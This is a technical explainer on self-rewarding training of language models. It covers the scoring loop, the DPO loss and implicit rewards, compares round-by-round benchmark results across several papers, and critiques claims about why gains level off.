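# Why self-rewarding training of language models levels off after a few rounds, and what has been tried to restore the preference signal

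## How one round of self-rewarding training works

In self-rewarding training, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them itself, and then trains to prefer its best-scored answer to its worst. Other methods that train on comparisons between answers usually get them from people or from a separate reward model trained to predict what people would prefer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) proposed self-rewarding training in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that the usual methods are limited by the amount and quality of human comparisons, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model trains.

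If each round makes the model better at both answering and judging, the next round starts from better training data, and the model should keep improving. But the gains often shrink after a few rounds, and in some experiments the model gets worse. Yuan and colleagues saw gains in every round they ran, but expected the effect to saturate in realistic settings.

### The loop

The procedure starts from a pretrained model (Llama 2 70B in the original experiments) and two small sets of seed examples. The first set, used to train the model to answer prompts, has 3,200 prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations with human rankings. Yuan and colleagues took only top-ranked opening turns in English. The second set is used to train the model to judge answers. Open Assistant has human rankings of several answers to the same prompt but no written grades,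 so the researchers had a model fine-tuned on the first set write a justification and a score for each answer, then kept the gradings whose order agreed with the human ranking. They also removed some of the examples with a score of 4, because so many had that score, which left 1,630 judging examples for training.

Supervised fine-tuning on both sets trains the model to reproduce the example outputs, so that it can both answer and grade. When Yuan and colleagues left out the judging set, the model did not always give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give clustered at 4. The same number of new prompts then yielded 541 training pairs for the first round of preference training, compared with 3,964 when the judging set was included.

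After that the loop proper begins:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the seed prompts.
2. The model in training samples four answers to each prompt. Sampling picks each word partly at random, so the four differ.
3. The same model grades every answer three times, and the average of the three grades is the answer's score.
4. The highest-scored answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scored the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair. The two answers in between go unused.
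5. The model trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), and the resulting model goes back to the sampling step with new prompts.

The model grades answers by following a prompt, so it is called a prompted judge or "LLM-as-a-Judge". The prompt contains the question, the answer and a five-point scale on which points add up. An answer earns one point for being relevant, another for covering a substantial part of the question and a third for dealing usefully with its basic elements. It earns a fourth if it is well organized and reads as an AI assistant's direct and complete reply, and a fifth if it shows expert knowledge, fits the question closely and contains nothing superfluous. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words, then the total. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prompt that described five levels of quality and asked the model to pick one. The resulting grades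 agreed with human rankings far less often, which they attributed to the difficulty of breaking a single choice into parts.

The average of three whole-number grades from 0 to 5 can take only sixteen values, so ties are likely, especially among good answers.

Although the preference pairs come from the model alone, the loop relies on both an outside prompt writer and an outside judge that helps decide when to stop training. Every 200 steps, Yuan and colleagues saved a copy of the model and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare that copy's answers to 253 validation prompts with the previous copy's answers.

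### The DPO loss

Once the pairs exist, something has to turn "this answer is better than that one" into a change in the model's parameters. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, do it with a single loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)} \log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \Delta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}
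$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for winning) and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for losing).
- $N$ is the number of preference pairs. The sum runs over all of them, so the loss is an average.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer. The reference model stays frozen during training.
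- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how far the model moves from the reference; a larger value holds it closer. Yuan and colleagues use 0.1.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The log-ratio $\Delta(y)$ measures how much more or less probable an answer has become relative to the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen answer's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's, so it can fall even if both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability drops by a larger factor. Rafailov and colleagues show that the gradient gives more weight to pairs that the current model misorders more badly.

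The judge's scores determine which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but they don't appear in the formula. A pair scored 5 and 1 therefore enters the loss in the same way as a pair scored 4.33 and 4.

Papers differ in which model they use as the reference. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reset it each round to the model that starts that round. Yuan and colleagues do not state which model they use.

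### One prompt from sampling to training pair

Given a made-up prompt such as "How do I get candle wax out of a cotton tablecloth?", the model samples four answers and grades each one three times.

| Answer | What it contains | Three grades | Score | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Scrape off the hard wax, iron the cloth between sheets of paper, then treat the dye stain and wash | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | chosen |
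| B | The same steps, without the dye stain | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | none |
| C | One sentence: wash it in hot water | 1, 2, 1 | 1.33 | rejected |
| D | The ironing method, after a long paragraph on the history of candles | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | none |

The training pair is the prompt with A as chosen and C as rejected. No small change in the grades would lift C above D, but A ranks first because of a single point out of six grades, and sampling the judge again might well have put B first. That would do little harm for this prompt, because B is also far better than C. If all four answers had been about as good as A and B, luck in the grading could have determined both the chosen and the rejected answer.

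DPO then trains the model on this pair. Suppose the model starts the round as its own reference and gives A, a long answer, a log-probability of −120, and C, a short one, −20. Because the model and the reference agree at first, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, about 0.69. After some training, A's log-probability is −117 and C's is −24. A has gained 3 and C has lost 4, so with $\beta=0.1$ the number inside $\sigma$ is $0.1\times(3+4)=0.7$, and the loss has fallen to about 0.40. C is still much more probable than A, mainly because it is short, but A is now more probable than it was under the reference, and C is less probable.

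### The implicit reward

The numbers in that example already contain another way for a model to score answers. Rafailov and colleagues begin from the standard aim of preference training, which is to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ while paying a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the reference model. The model that does best at this has a known form,

$$
\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),
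$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$
r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).
$$

$Z(x)$ is hard to compute because it sums over every possible answer, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption, sets the probability that one answer beats another to $\sigma$ of this difference. Substituting the reward formula into that model gives the DPO loss. Without the $Z(x)$ term, an answer's reward is $\beta$ times its log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference, with $\beta$ multiplying the whole difference. This quantity is called the implicit reward, and in the tablecloth example it is +0.3 for A and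 −0.4 for C.

A model trained with DPO can therefore rank new answers without writing an evaluation of them. Chen and colleagues build a training loop on this, called DICE. They sample several answers, compute each one's implicit reward from the current model and the model from one round earlier, adjust for length, and take the best and worst answers as the pair. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) do much the same with five answers per prompt, but they always compare against the initial model, before any of their own fine-tuning. They use implicit rewards because they work with models of about 7 billion parameters, which they think cannot follow a grading prompt well enough to produce usable scores.

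When CREAM's first preference round begins, the model has been through supervised fine-tuning but not DPO. So the score in that round is how much fine-tuning raised each answer's probability, which is a rather indirect measure of quality.

A prompted judge gives coarse grades, and the loop drops a prompt from the training set when all its answers get the same grade. The implicit reward is a real number and is almost never the same for two different answers, so nearly every prompt yields a preference pair, even when all the answers are equally good. The implicit reward is also somewhat circular, because the answer it scores highest is the one whose probability earlier training has raised the most, and the new round raises that probability further relative to the other answers.

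### How papers count rounds

A round here means one pass of sampling, scoring and preference training. Supervised fine-tuning before the first round does not count. The papers number their models in other ways, and the same label can stand for different amounts of training from one paper to another.

Papers on self-rewarding training number their models differently. Yuan and colleagues call the pretrained model M0 and the fine-tuned model M1, so the first preference round produces M2. The CREAM paper by Wang and colleagues uses the same numbering. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which adds judge training to the loop, does not number the fine-tuned model and calls the result of the first preference round M1. The Temporal Self-Rewarding paper by Wang and colleagues calls the fine-tuned model M0 and the first preference round "iteration 0".

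| Paper | Fine-tuned model, before round 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | M1, "Iteration 1" | M2, "Iteration 2" | M3, "Iteration 3" |
| Wang and colleagues, *CREAM* | M1 | M2 | M3 |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | no number | M1, "Iteration 1" | M2, "Iteration 2" |
| Wang and colleagues, *Temporal Self-Rewarding* | M0 | M1, "iteration 0" | M2, "iteration 1" |

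"Iteration 1" can thus mean zero, one, or two preference rounds. The "three iterations" of the original paper include only two rounds of self-rewarding. DICE doesn't fit the table well, because Chen and colleagues start from a model that has already had a pass of DPO on an existing preference dataset. Their round 1 is therefore the model's second pass of DPO but its first on self-scored pairs.

The amount of training in a round varies. Yuan and colleagues used 3,964 preference pairs in their first round and 6,942 in the next. *Meta-Rewarding* uses 5,000 prompts per round, generates seven answers to each prompt, and grades each answer eleven times.

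### The three chat benchmarks

Most of this work measures progress on three public tests in which another language model does the grading.

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a grader based on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, and 50% means parity with the baseline. The grader tends to favor longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the baseline model's own win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed. Their correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the grader's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then recomputes the win rate with the length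 difference set to zero. The same requests moved this length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%.

Arena-Hard also compares answers in pairs, but its questions are harder and its baseline is an older GPT-4. MT-Bench asks questions with follow-ups in eight categories, from writing to mathematics, and the grader scores each reply out of 10.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable because the grader can differ. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade all three tests in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper. A model that learns to score well with a language-model judge in training may also score well with a language-model grader for the wrong reasons, a concern Yuan and colleagues raise about their own evaluation. CREAM's main tests avoid this problem by using science, commonsense and arithmetic questions with known answers, though such questions are a poor measure of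 how well a model chats.

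## What the scores show round by round

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* describes earlier self-rewarding methods as prone to "rapid saturation". In the CREAM paper, Wang and colleagues write that gains in models of about 7 billion parameters may diminish after several rounds. The published scores only partly support this. Some runs flatten by the third or fourth round, but some get worse, and others were still improving when the researchers stopped.

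A model that stops improving may have run out of useful preference pairs, while one that gets worse is probably learning something harmful from the pairs it trains on. A run that ended early is weak evidence for either explanation.

### Scores of the ordinary method

The table covers the ordinary method, without later modifications. "Start" is the fine-tuned model before the first round. The *Meta-Rewarding* baseline differs from the ordinary method only in having a rule against long answers. It chooses the shortest of the answers that score close to the top and rejects the longest of those close to the bottom.

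| Paper | Model | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | AlpacaEval win rate | 9.94 | 15.38 | 20.44 | – | – | – |
| | | MT-Bench | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 | – | – | – |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, baseline | Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 25.47 | 26.93 | 30.38 | 34.87 | 35.49 | – |
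| | | Arena-Hard | 24.2 | 23.2 | 26.3 | 28.2 | 27.3 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *Temporal Self-Rewarding*, baseline | Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval win rate | 5.96 | 10.99 | 15.71 | 17.08 | 19.69 | – |
| | | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 8.73 | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 | – |
| | | Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 | – |
| | | MT-Bench | 4.81 | 5.33 | 5.60 | 5.74 | 5.66 | – |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 19.96 | 29.42 | 33.51 | 33.14 | 35.57 | – |
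| | | Arena-Hard | 13.0 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 34.8 | 38.9 | – |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 11.45 | 19.82 | 21.66 | 20.24 | 21.53 | – |
| | | Arena-Hard | 12.7 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 22.0 | 21.5 | – |
| | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.72 | 17.98 | 18.97 | 26.15 | 25.48 | – |
| | | Arena-Hard | 6.3 | 9.1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 12.8 | – |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 2.99 | 3.93 | 2.74 | 2.57 | 3.37 | – |
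| | | Arena-Hard | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.3 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, *CREAM*, baseline | Llama 3 | Mean accuracy, five tests | 80.24 | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| | Llama 2 | Mean accuracy, five tests | 49.35 | 48.00 | 40.08 | – | – | – |

Comparisons along a row are safer than comparisons between papers, because the papers use different graders and starting models. Among the Llama runs with 8 billion parameters, the one in *Meta-Rewarding* starts at a length-controlled win rate of 25.47% and the one in Temporal Self-Rewarding starts at 8.73%. This is partly because *Meta-Rewarding* begins with a model that already follows instructions well, whereas the Temporal Self-Rewarding runs begin with a pretrained model and 5,000 examples of good answers.

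### Runs that ended while still rising

Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds of preference training. Their model's win rate rose by 5.4 points in the first round and 5.1 in the second, so the gains barely slowed. They also had GPT-4 compare successive models on 256 prompts. The round-one model beat the fine-tuned model on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%. The round-two model beat the round-one model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. In a blind test on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models to a fine-tuned baseline by a growing margin.

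Answer length makes these gains harder to interpret. The model's answers on AlpacaEval grew 42% longer in round one and another 64% longer in round two. Yuan and colleagues report only the ordinary win rate, which tends to be higher for longer answers, so length may account for part of the second-round gain.

The 70B model in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper is better evidence that improvement can continue. It gained 5.6 points on Arena-Hard in round three and another 4.1 in round four. The paper gives no error range for this model, but the ranges in *Meta-Rewarding* are about 2 points either way at somewhat lower scores, so the 4.1-point gain is probably real. The model's length-controlled win rate also rose by 2.4 points in round four, after barely moving in round three.

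Their 8B model was also still improving on AlpacaEval. Wang and colleagues write that self-rewarding needs four rounds to peak, but they ran only four, so the AlpacaEval peak could come later. Every model in the paper except the smallest had its best ordinary AlpacaEval win rate in the last round, when Qwen rose from 15.65% to 18.14% and Mistral from 24.10% to 27.58%.

*Meta-Rewarding*'s own method also belongs in this group. It trains the model on pairs of answers and pairs of judgments in the first two rounds, and on pairs of answers alone in the last two. The model's length-controlled win rate was 27.85% after the first round, then 32.66%, 35.45% and 39.44%. The last round added 4.0 points, compared with 2.8 in the round before. The model's Arena-Hard scores over the four rounds were 25.1, 27.4, 27.6 and 29.1.

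### Runs that flatten

The most familiar example of a plateau is the self-rewarding baseline in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which gained 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5 points of length-controlled win rate in its first three rounds but only 0.6 in the fourth. Because the gains were growing until then, nothing in the first three rounds suggested a plateau.

A change of 0.6 is too small to distinguish from zero. The paper gives no error range for AlpacaEval, but a rough one for the ordinary win rate is easy to work out. With 805 prompts and a win rate near 35%, the standard error is at most

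$$
\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{805}}\approx 0.017,
$$

or 1.7 points, which makes a 95% interval of up to about 3.3 points either way. Successive models answer the same prompts, so the error in the difference between them is probably smaller than two separate intervals would suggest, but 0.6 is still well inside it.

Details of the evaluation can also move the score by more than 0.6 points. *Meta-Rewarding* lists Llama 3 8B Instruct, before any further training, at 22.92%, but the researchers got 24.57% when they evaluated the same model themselves. They think this is probably because the prompt format was different.

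The fourth-round result also depends on the strength of the length penalty in the training data. The researchers repeated that round of the baseline with several penalty settings. The width in the table is the largest score difference at which the rule treats answers as equally good, given as a share of the gap between the prompt's best and worst scores.

| Length rule in round four | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length, characters |
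|---|---|---|---|
| Model after round three, for comparison | 34.87 | 34.59 | 1,967 |
| No rule | 34.68 | 36.11 | 2,063 |
| Width 0.1 (the published baseline) | 35.49 | 35.37 | 2,005 |
| Width 0.3 | 35.83 | 31.95 | 1,806 |
| Filter on answers longer than 2,500 | 32.90 | 33.33 | 1,982 |

The fourth round raises the length-controlled win rate by 1.0 point or lowers it by 2.0, depending on the setting. With a width of 0.3, the length-controlled win rate rises while the ordinary one falls by 2.6 points. The claim that this baseline saturates in round four therefore depends partly on the choice of setting, which has little to do with whether the model has stopped learning.

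The comparison with *Meta-Rewarding*'s own method is fragile for a related reason. The two methods were 0.6 points apart after round three, and the gap widened to its final 4.0 points in round four. In that round the baseline used a width of 0.1 and the new method used 0.4, although their answers were almost equally long. On Arena-Hard the final scores were 27.3 and 29.1, each with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 2 points, so the two methods can't be distinguished on that test.

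Several drops in the main table are also too small to count as decline. The *Meta-Rewarding* baseline fell from 28.2 to 27.3 on Arena-Hard in round four, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 9.4 to 8.8, but the intervals are about 1.3 points either way. These intervals reflect the uncertainty from testing a fixed model on a limited set of questions. They don't include the variation from training the same model again with different random choices.

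The *Meta-Rewarding* baseline looks worse on MT-Bench than on AlpacaEval. Its MT-Bench scores on opening questions did not improve, and its scores on follow-up questions typically fell by more than 0.2 out of 10. The training data contained only single questions, which may explain the drop on follow-up questions but not the lack of progress on opening ones.

Qwen is a better example of an early plateau. Its length-controlled win rate stayed between 19.8% and 21.7% from round one to round four, while its ordinary win rate rose from 12.92% to 18.14%. Longer answers may explain part of that rise. Wang and colleagues report answer lengths only for Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers grew by 35% over the first two rounds and by 5% over the next two.

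Mistral's length-controlled win rate rose 1.0 point in round two and 7.2 points in round three, then fell 0.7 points in round four. Short runs can therefore be misleading, since stopping after round two would have suggested a plateau just before the largest gain of the run. Llama 3.2 3B never rose much, so it has no plateau in the usual sense.

### Runs that get worse

The only run in the table with more than four rounds is also the one that ends in a steep decline. That run, the Llama 3 baseline in the CREAM paper, gained 0.75 points of average accuracy in round one and then lost 0.3, 1.4, 3.8 and 7.0 points in the next four. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, fell from 78.39 before preference training to 59.29 after round five. Llama 2, a weaker model, lost 1.4 points in its first round and 7.9 in its second.

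This curve comes from an experiment that differs in several important ways from the one behind the AlpacaEval series, so it shouldn't be treated as a continuation of that series or as evidence that a plateau in round four leads to collapse in round five.

The scoring method is one of them. CREAM's baseline ranks answers by implicit reward, while the other runs in the table use a prompted judge. Wang and colleagues also tried a prompted judge with their models, and performance fell in the first round. A prompted judge worked better in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper, which used models of similar size, perhaps because the researchers had first fine-tuned those models on 1,871 grading examples that GPT-4o helped produce.

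CREAM also uses a different measure, accuracy on questions with known answers, which can give a very different impression from chat tests even for the same model. Yuan and colleagues tested their 70B model on both. Its AlpacaEval win rate doubled, but its accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, fell from 57.51 to 54.51 and then 53.13. The average across the five accuracy tests in their main results fell from 61.5 to 60.1 to 59.1. On those tests alone, the run would count as a decline from the first round, with losses about as large as those in CREAM's second and third rounds.

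Yuan and colleagues expected some loss because their training prompts had little to do with the skills that these tests measure. That explanation does not fit CREAM, where Wang and colleagues included questions from the training sets of all the tests they used in their training prompts. Accuracy scores also do not always fall. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper, the scores for Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed after round two, and GSM8K accuracy rose from 0.546 to 0.550.

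The amount of training per round also differs between papers. Wang and colleagues ran their CREAM method for five rounds with about 9,600 prompts in each, roughly twice as many as in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper, and used twice the learning rate. Five rounds would need about 48,000 prompts, but the pool held only 21,000, so the later rounds probably reused prompts. If the baseline followed the same schedule, some of its late decline could come from repeated training on the same prompts.

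A side experiment in CREAM suggests how much the scores can vary by chance. Wang and colleagues multiplied the baseline's DPO loss by 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and got average accuracies after round one of 81.29, 80.62 and 80.99. They compare a smaller weight to a lower learning rate, but AdamW, the optimizer they use, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which should cancel most of the effect of a constant factor. The differences may therefore be largely chance. If so, the gain of 0.75 in round one and the loss of 0.3 in round two could be chance too, and it is hard to say when the model peaked. The losses in rounds four and five are far too large to explain this way.

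The clearest reversal on chat tests in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper comes from a different procedure, in which Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own top-scored answers without using any rejected ones. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 8.73% to 9.58% in two rounds, then fell to 6.63% by round four.

### A decline that came from wrong labels

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) report that the length-controlled win rate of their ordinary iterative DPO baseline against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% after round two to 23.4% after round three. Iterative DPO repeats the cycle of sampling answers and training on pairs of them, but does not require the model to score its own answers.

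In this run, Llama 3.2 3B first trains on pairs that people labeled. For later rounds it writes new answers, but the run is not self-rewarding because a separate reward model, UltraRM-13B, scores them. Fu and Xue then swap the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10% of the pairs.

They also varied the share of swapped pairs. The scores below are win rates against the fine-tuned starting model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano, so 50% means no improvement.

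| Share of pairs swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

Without swapped pairs, the model's gains shrank each round, from 8.2 points to 3.8 and then 1.9. With 10% or 30% of the pairs swapped, the model improved for two rounds and then got worse. With 50% swapped, the labels carried no information, and the score stayed close to where it began.

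Fu and Xue varied only the labels, so their experiment is more direct evidence about a cause than any comparison between papers. Wrong labels can make scores fall instead of leveling off. But the gains shrink even without added errors, so scores can level off without label errors of this kind. The experiment also swapped labels at random, whereas a model that scores its own answers may repeat the same mistakes.

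### The pattern that remains

The five models in the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper went through the same procedure with the same grader, so they are the best available basis for an average. Their length-controlled win rates rose by an average of 5.7 points in round one, 1.9 in round two, and 1.2 in each of rounds three and four. The gains shrank most after the first round.

The model's starting point may explain much of this. In that paper, the model had no preference training before the first round, so it had a lot to gain. *Meta-Rewarding* starts from a model that already follows instructions well, and its baseline gained only 1.5 points in round one and more than that in each of the next two rounds. A large first gain followed by smaller ones could reflect how little training the model had before, rather than a fault in the self-rewarding loop.

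The slowdown is also uneven, with four of the five models gaining more in round four than in round three. If the models all shared one batch of prompts per round, a less useful batch in round three would be enough to cause this.

Replacing the model's own scores with outside ones does not remove the slowdown. Wang and colleagues repeated the Llama 3.1 8B baseline with Auto-J 13B, a separate model built to judge answers. The ordinary win rate rose to 28.94%, compared with 19.69% under self-scoring, but the gains after round one were 8.5, 5.3 and 0.9 points. The length-controlled win rate fell from 21.43% to 19.59% in the last round, while Arena-Hard kept rising, from 12.0 to 13.8. The CREAM paper tested the Llama 3 baseline with an outside reward model and the correct answers to the test-style questions. Average accuracy reached 83.09 after round one and slipped to 82.12 after round two, mostly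 because of a drop on GSM8K. Better scores raised the results in both experiments, but something other than self-scoring must also limit how long the gains last.

For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, gains on chat tests are often too small to measure reliably by round three or four, though not always, since Mistral's score jumped in round three. The newer 70B model kept gaining on Arena-Hard through round four. No self-rewarding run in the table shows a drop on AlpacaEval or Arena-Hard that clearly exceeds measurement error. The severe declines were on accuracy tests, in one paper's runs with implicit rewards. More than half of Llama 3's decline from its peak on those tests came in round five, which no other run in the table reached.

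## Why similar chosen and rejected answers weaken training

The slowdown persisted when researchers replaced the model's own scores with better ones from outside, so part of the cause may lie in the answers. In the Temporal Self-Rewarding paper, Wang and colleagues argue that the chosen and rejected answers become more alike every round, until DPO can learn almost nothing from the difference between them. Their measurements are good evidence that the two answers grew closer in quality. But their proof that this stops learning has serious gaps, and the model in their own experiment kept improving.

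### The argument

The same model writes both the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. As training improves the model, its worst answers get better along with its best ones, and Wang and colleagues argue that the gap between them narrows. Many of a capable model's answers to the same prompt are then close paraphrases of each other. A trained network gives texts with similar meanings similar internal representations, which are the vectors of numbers it computes to predict the next word. So the representations of the chosen and rejected answers also converge.

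The rest of the argument concerns the gradient, the vector that sets the direction and size of a training step. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$
\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]}_{\text{difference of gradients}},\qquad \hat r=\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)].
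$$

The margin $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Inside the square brackets is the change that would make the chosen answer more probable, minus the change that would do the same for the rejected answer. Wang and colleagues claim that the size of this difference obeys

$$
\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big\|\;\le\; C\,\|h_w-h_l\|,
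$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the representations of the two answers and $C$ is a constant that depends on the pair. If the distance between the representations goes to zero, so does the difference of gradients. The weight never exceeds 1, so the whole gradient vanishes and training stalls.

To test this on Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade the chosen and rejected answers from each of four rounds. Using a fixed grader kept changes in the model's own grading standards from affecting the measurement. Over the four rounds, the gap between the two grades shrank ninefold, and the cosine similarity between the two answers' last-layer representations rose. However, the bound concerns the distance between the representations, while cosine similarity compares only their directions, and vectors that point the same way can still be far apart. They report no measurements of the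 gradients themselves, so only the proof connects the convergence they saw to weaker training.

### Three quantities that can shrink

A "vanishing signal" could mean any of three things:

- **A small quality gap.** The chosen answer is barely better than the rejected one.
- **A small difference of gradients.** Making the chosen answer more probable would change the parameters in nearly the same way as making the rejected one more probable.
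- **A small DPO weight.** The model already separates the two answers by a wide margin, so the loss has little left to gain from the pair.

The quality gap between two answers can change independently of how similar they are. A correct solution to an arithmetic problem and a copy with one wrong digit are almost the same text but differ greatly in quality. Two poems on different subjects can be equally good, yet training on each would move the parameters in very different directions.

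The weight depends little on how similar the answers are. When a round starts with the model as its own reference, the margin is zero and the weight is one half for every pair. In the tablecloth example, training raised the margin to 0.7 and lowered the weight to about 0.33. A falling weight means the model has learned the pair. Resetting the reference at the next round returns the weight to one half.

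Wang and colleagues confuse these quantities in their appendix. They treat a margin near zero as a symptom of similar answers, although every pair has a margin of zero at that point in training. They then claim that their remedy keeps the gradient strong by keeping the margin large and positive, but by their own formula, a margin of 3 leaves a weight of less than 0.05. If the remedy helps, it must work another way, such as by widening the quality gap.

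### Problems with the proof

Wang and colleagues derive the bound by treating an answer as a point in a continuous space. They assume a one-to-one map between answers and representations, replace the probability of a text with a probability density over representations, and apply the mean value theorem along the straight line from $h_l$ to $h_w$. But an answer is a string of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), and a derivative with respect to a token is undefined. Most points on the line correspond to no text, so the model defines no probability there.

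Switching to a density also introduces a factor $|\partial h/\partial y|$, which describes how the map stretches the space. This factor drops out of the gradient only if the map does not depend on the parameters $\theta$. But the representations come from the model's last layer, so they change whenever training changes the layers below.

Even without these problems, the bound would not guarantee that the gradient goes to zero. For one pair and one fixed model, $C$ is finite because a continuous function has a maximum on a closed line segment, but $C$ can be larger for another pair or in a later round. If the distance halves while $C$ doubles, for example, the bound does not change.

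A direct calculation suggests that the conclusion is also wrong in general. Suppose two answers are identical up to some point, where one continues with token $a$ and the other with token $b$. At that point the model has the same context for both, so it computes the same vector $z$ of scores for the possible next tokens, and hence the same vector $p$ of probabilities. Writing $e_a$ for a vector with a 1 in the position of token $a$ and zeros elsewhere, the difference of gradients with respect to the scores is

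$$
\nabla_z\log p_a-\nabla_z\log p_b=(e_a-p)-(e_b-p)=e_a-e_b.
$$

This vector has length $\sqrt2$ whether $a$ and $b$ are synonyms or opposites. Similarity does reduce the gradient in the lower layers, because that gradient depends on how much the output weights for the two tokens differ. It doesn't reduce the gradient on the output weights themselves. Later tokens can add to that gradient or cancel some of it, but they won't necessarily cancel all of it, and paraphrases usually differ in many places.

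So a pair of paraphrases can produce a gradient of ordinary size that has nothing to do with quality. One pair might favor "begin" over "start", and the next might favor the reverse. These gradients largely cancel when averaged over many pairs. Similar pairs more plausibly weaken training through this cancellation than through a gradient that vanishes for each pair.

### What similar pairs do in practice

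In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose nearly the opposite mechanism. They hypothesize that forcing a model to separate two similar and probable answers leads to an "overestimated gradient value", which in turn makes answers longer and less informative. They compared pairs that Mistral 7B Instruct wrote itself with pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from several models. The average similarity between the chosen and rejected answers was 0.86 for the self-written pairs and 0.64 for UltraFeedback. The self-written answers also had almost equal log-probabilities under the model, −107.8 for the chosen and −110.4 for the rejected, compared with −361.5 and −461.1 for UltraFeedback. They did not test the hypothesis by measuring gradients.

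The more similar pairs nevertheless produced the better model. With the same prompts, and with an outside model, PairRM, ranking the answers in both cases, switching from UltraFeedback's answers to self-written ones raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 20.8% to 23.7% and the Arena-Hard score from 13.6 to 17.6. Similarity was not the only difference, since self-written answers also reflect what the model currently does well and badly. But the result shows that quite similar pairs can still be useful.

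*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds that some similar pairs cause a harmful effect called likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answer. The lost probability goes to other answers, sometimes ones with the opposite meaning. This could make a model less safe even when it was being trained to refuse unsafe prompts. Removing the pairs with the most similar internal representations, as measured by a score named CHES, prevented the damage. Because these pairs caused the damage, their gradient cannot have been close to zero.

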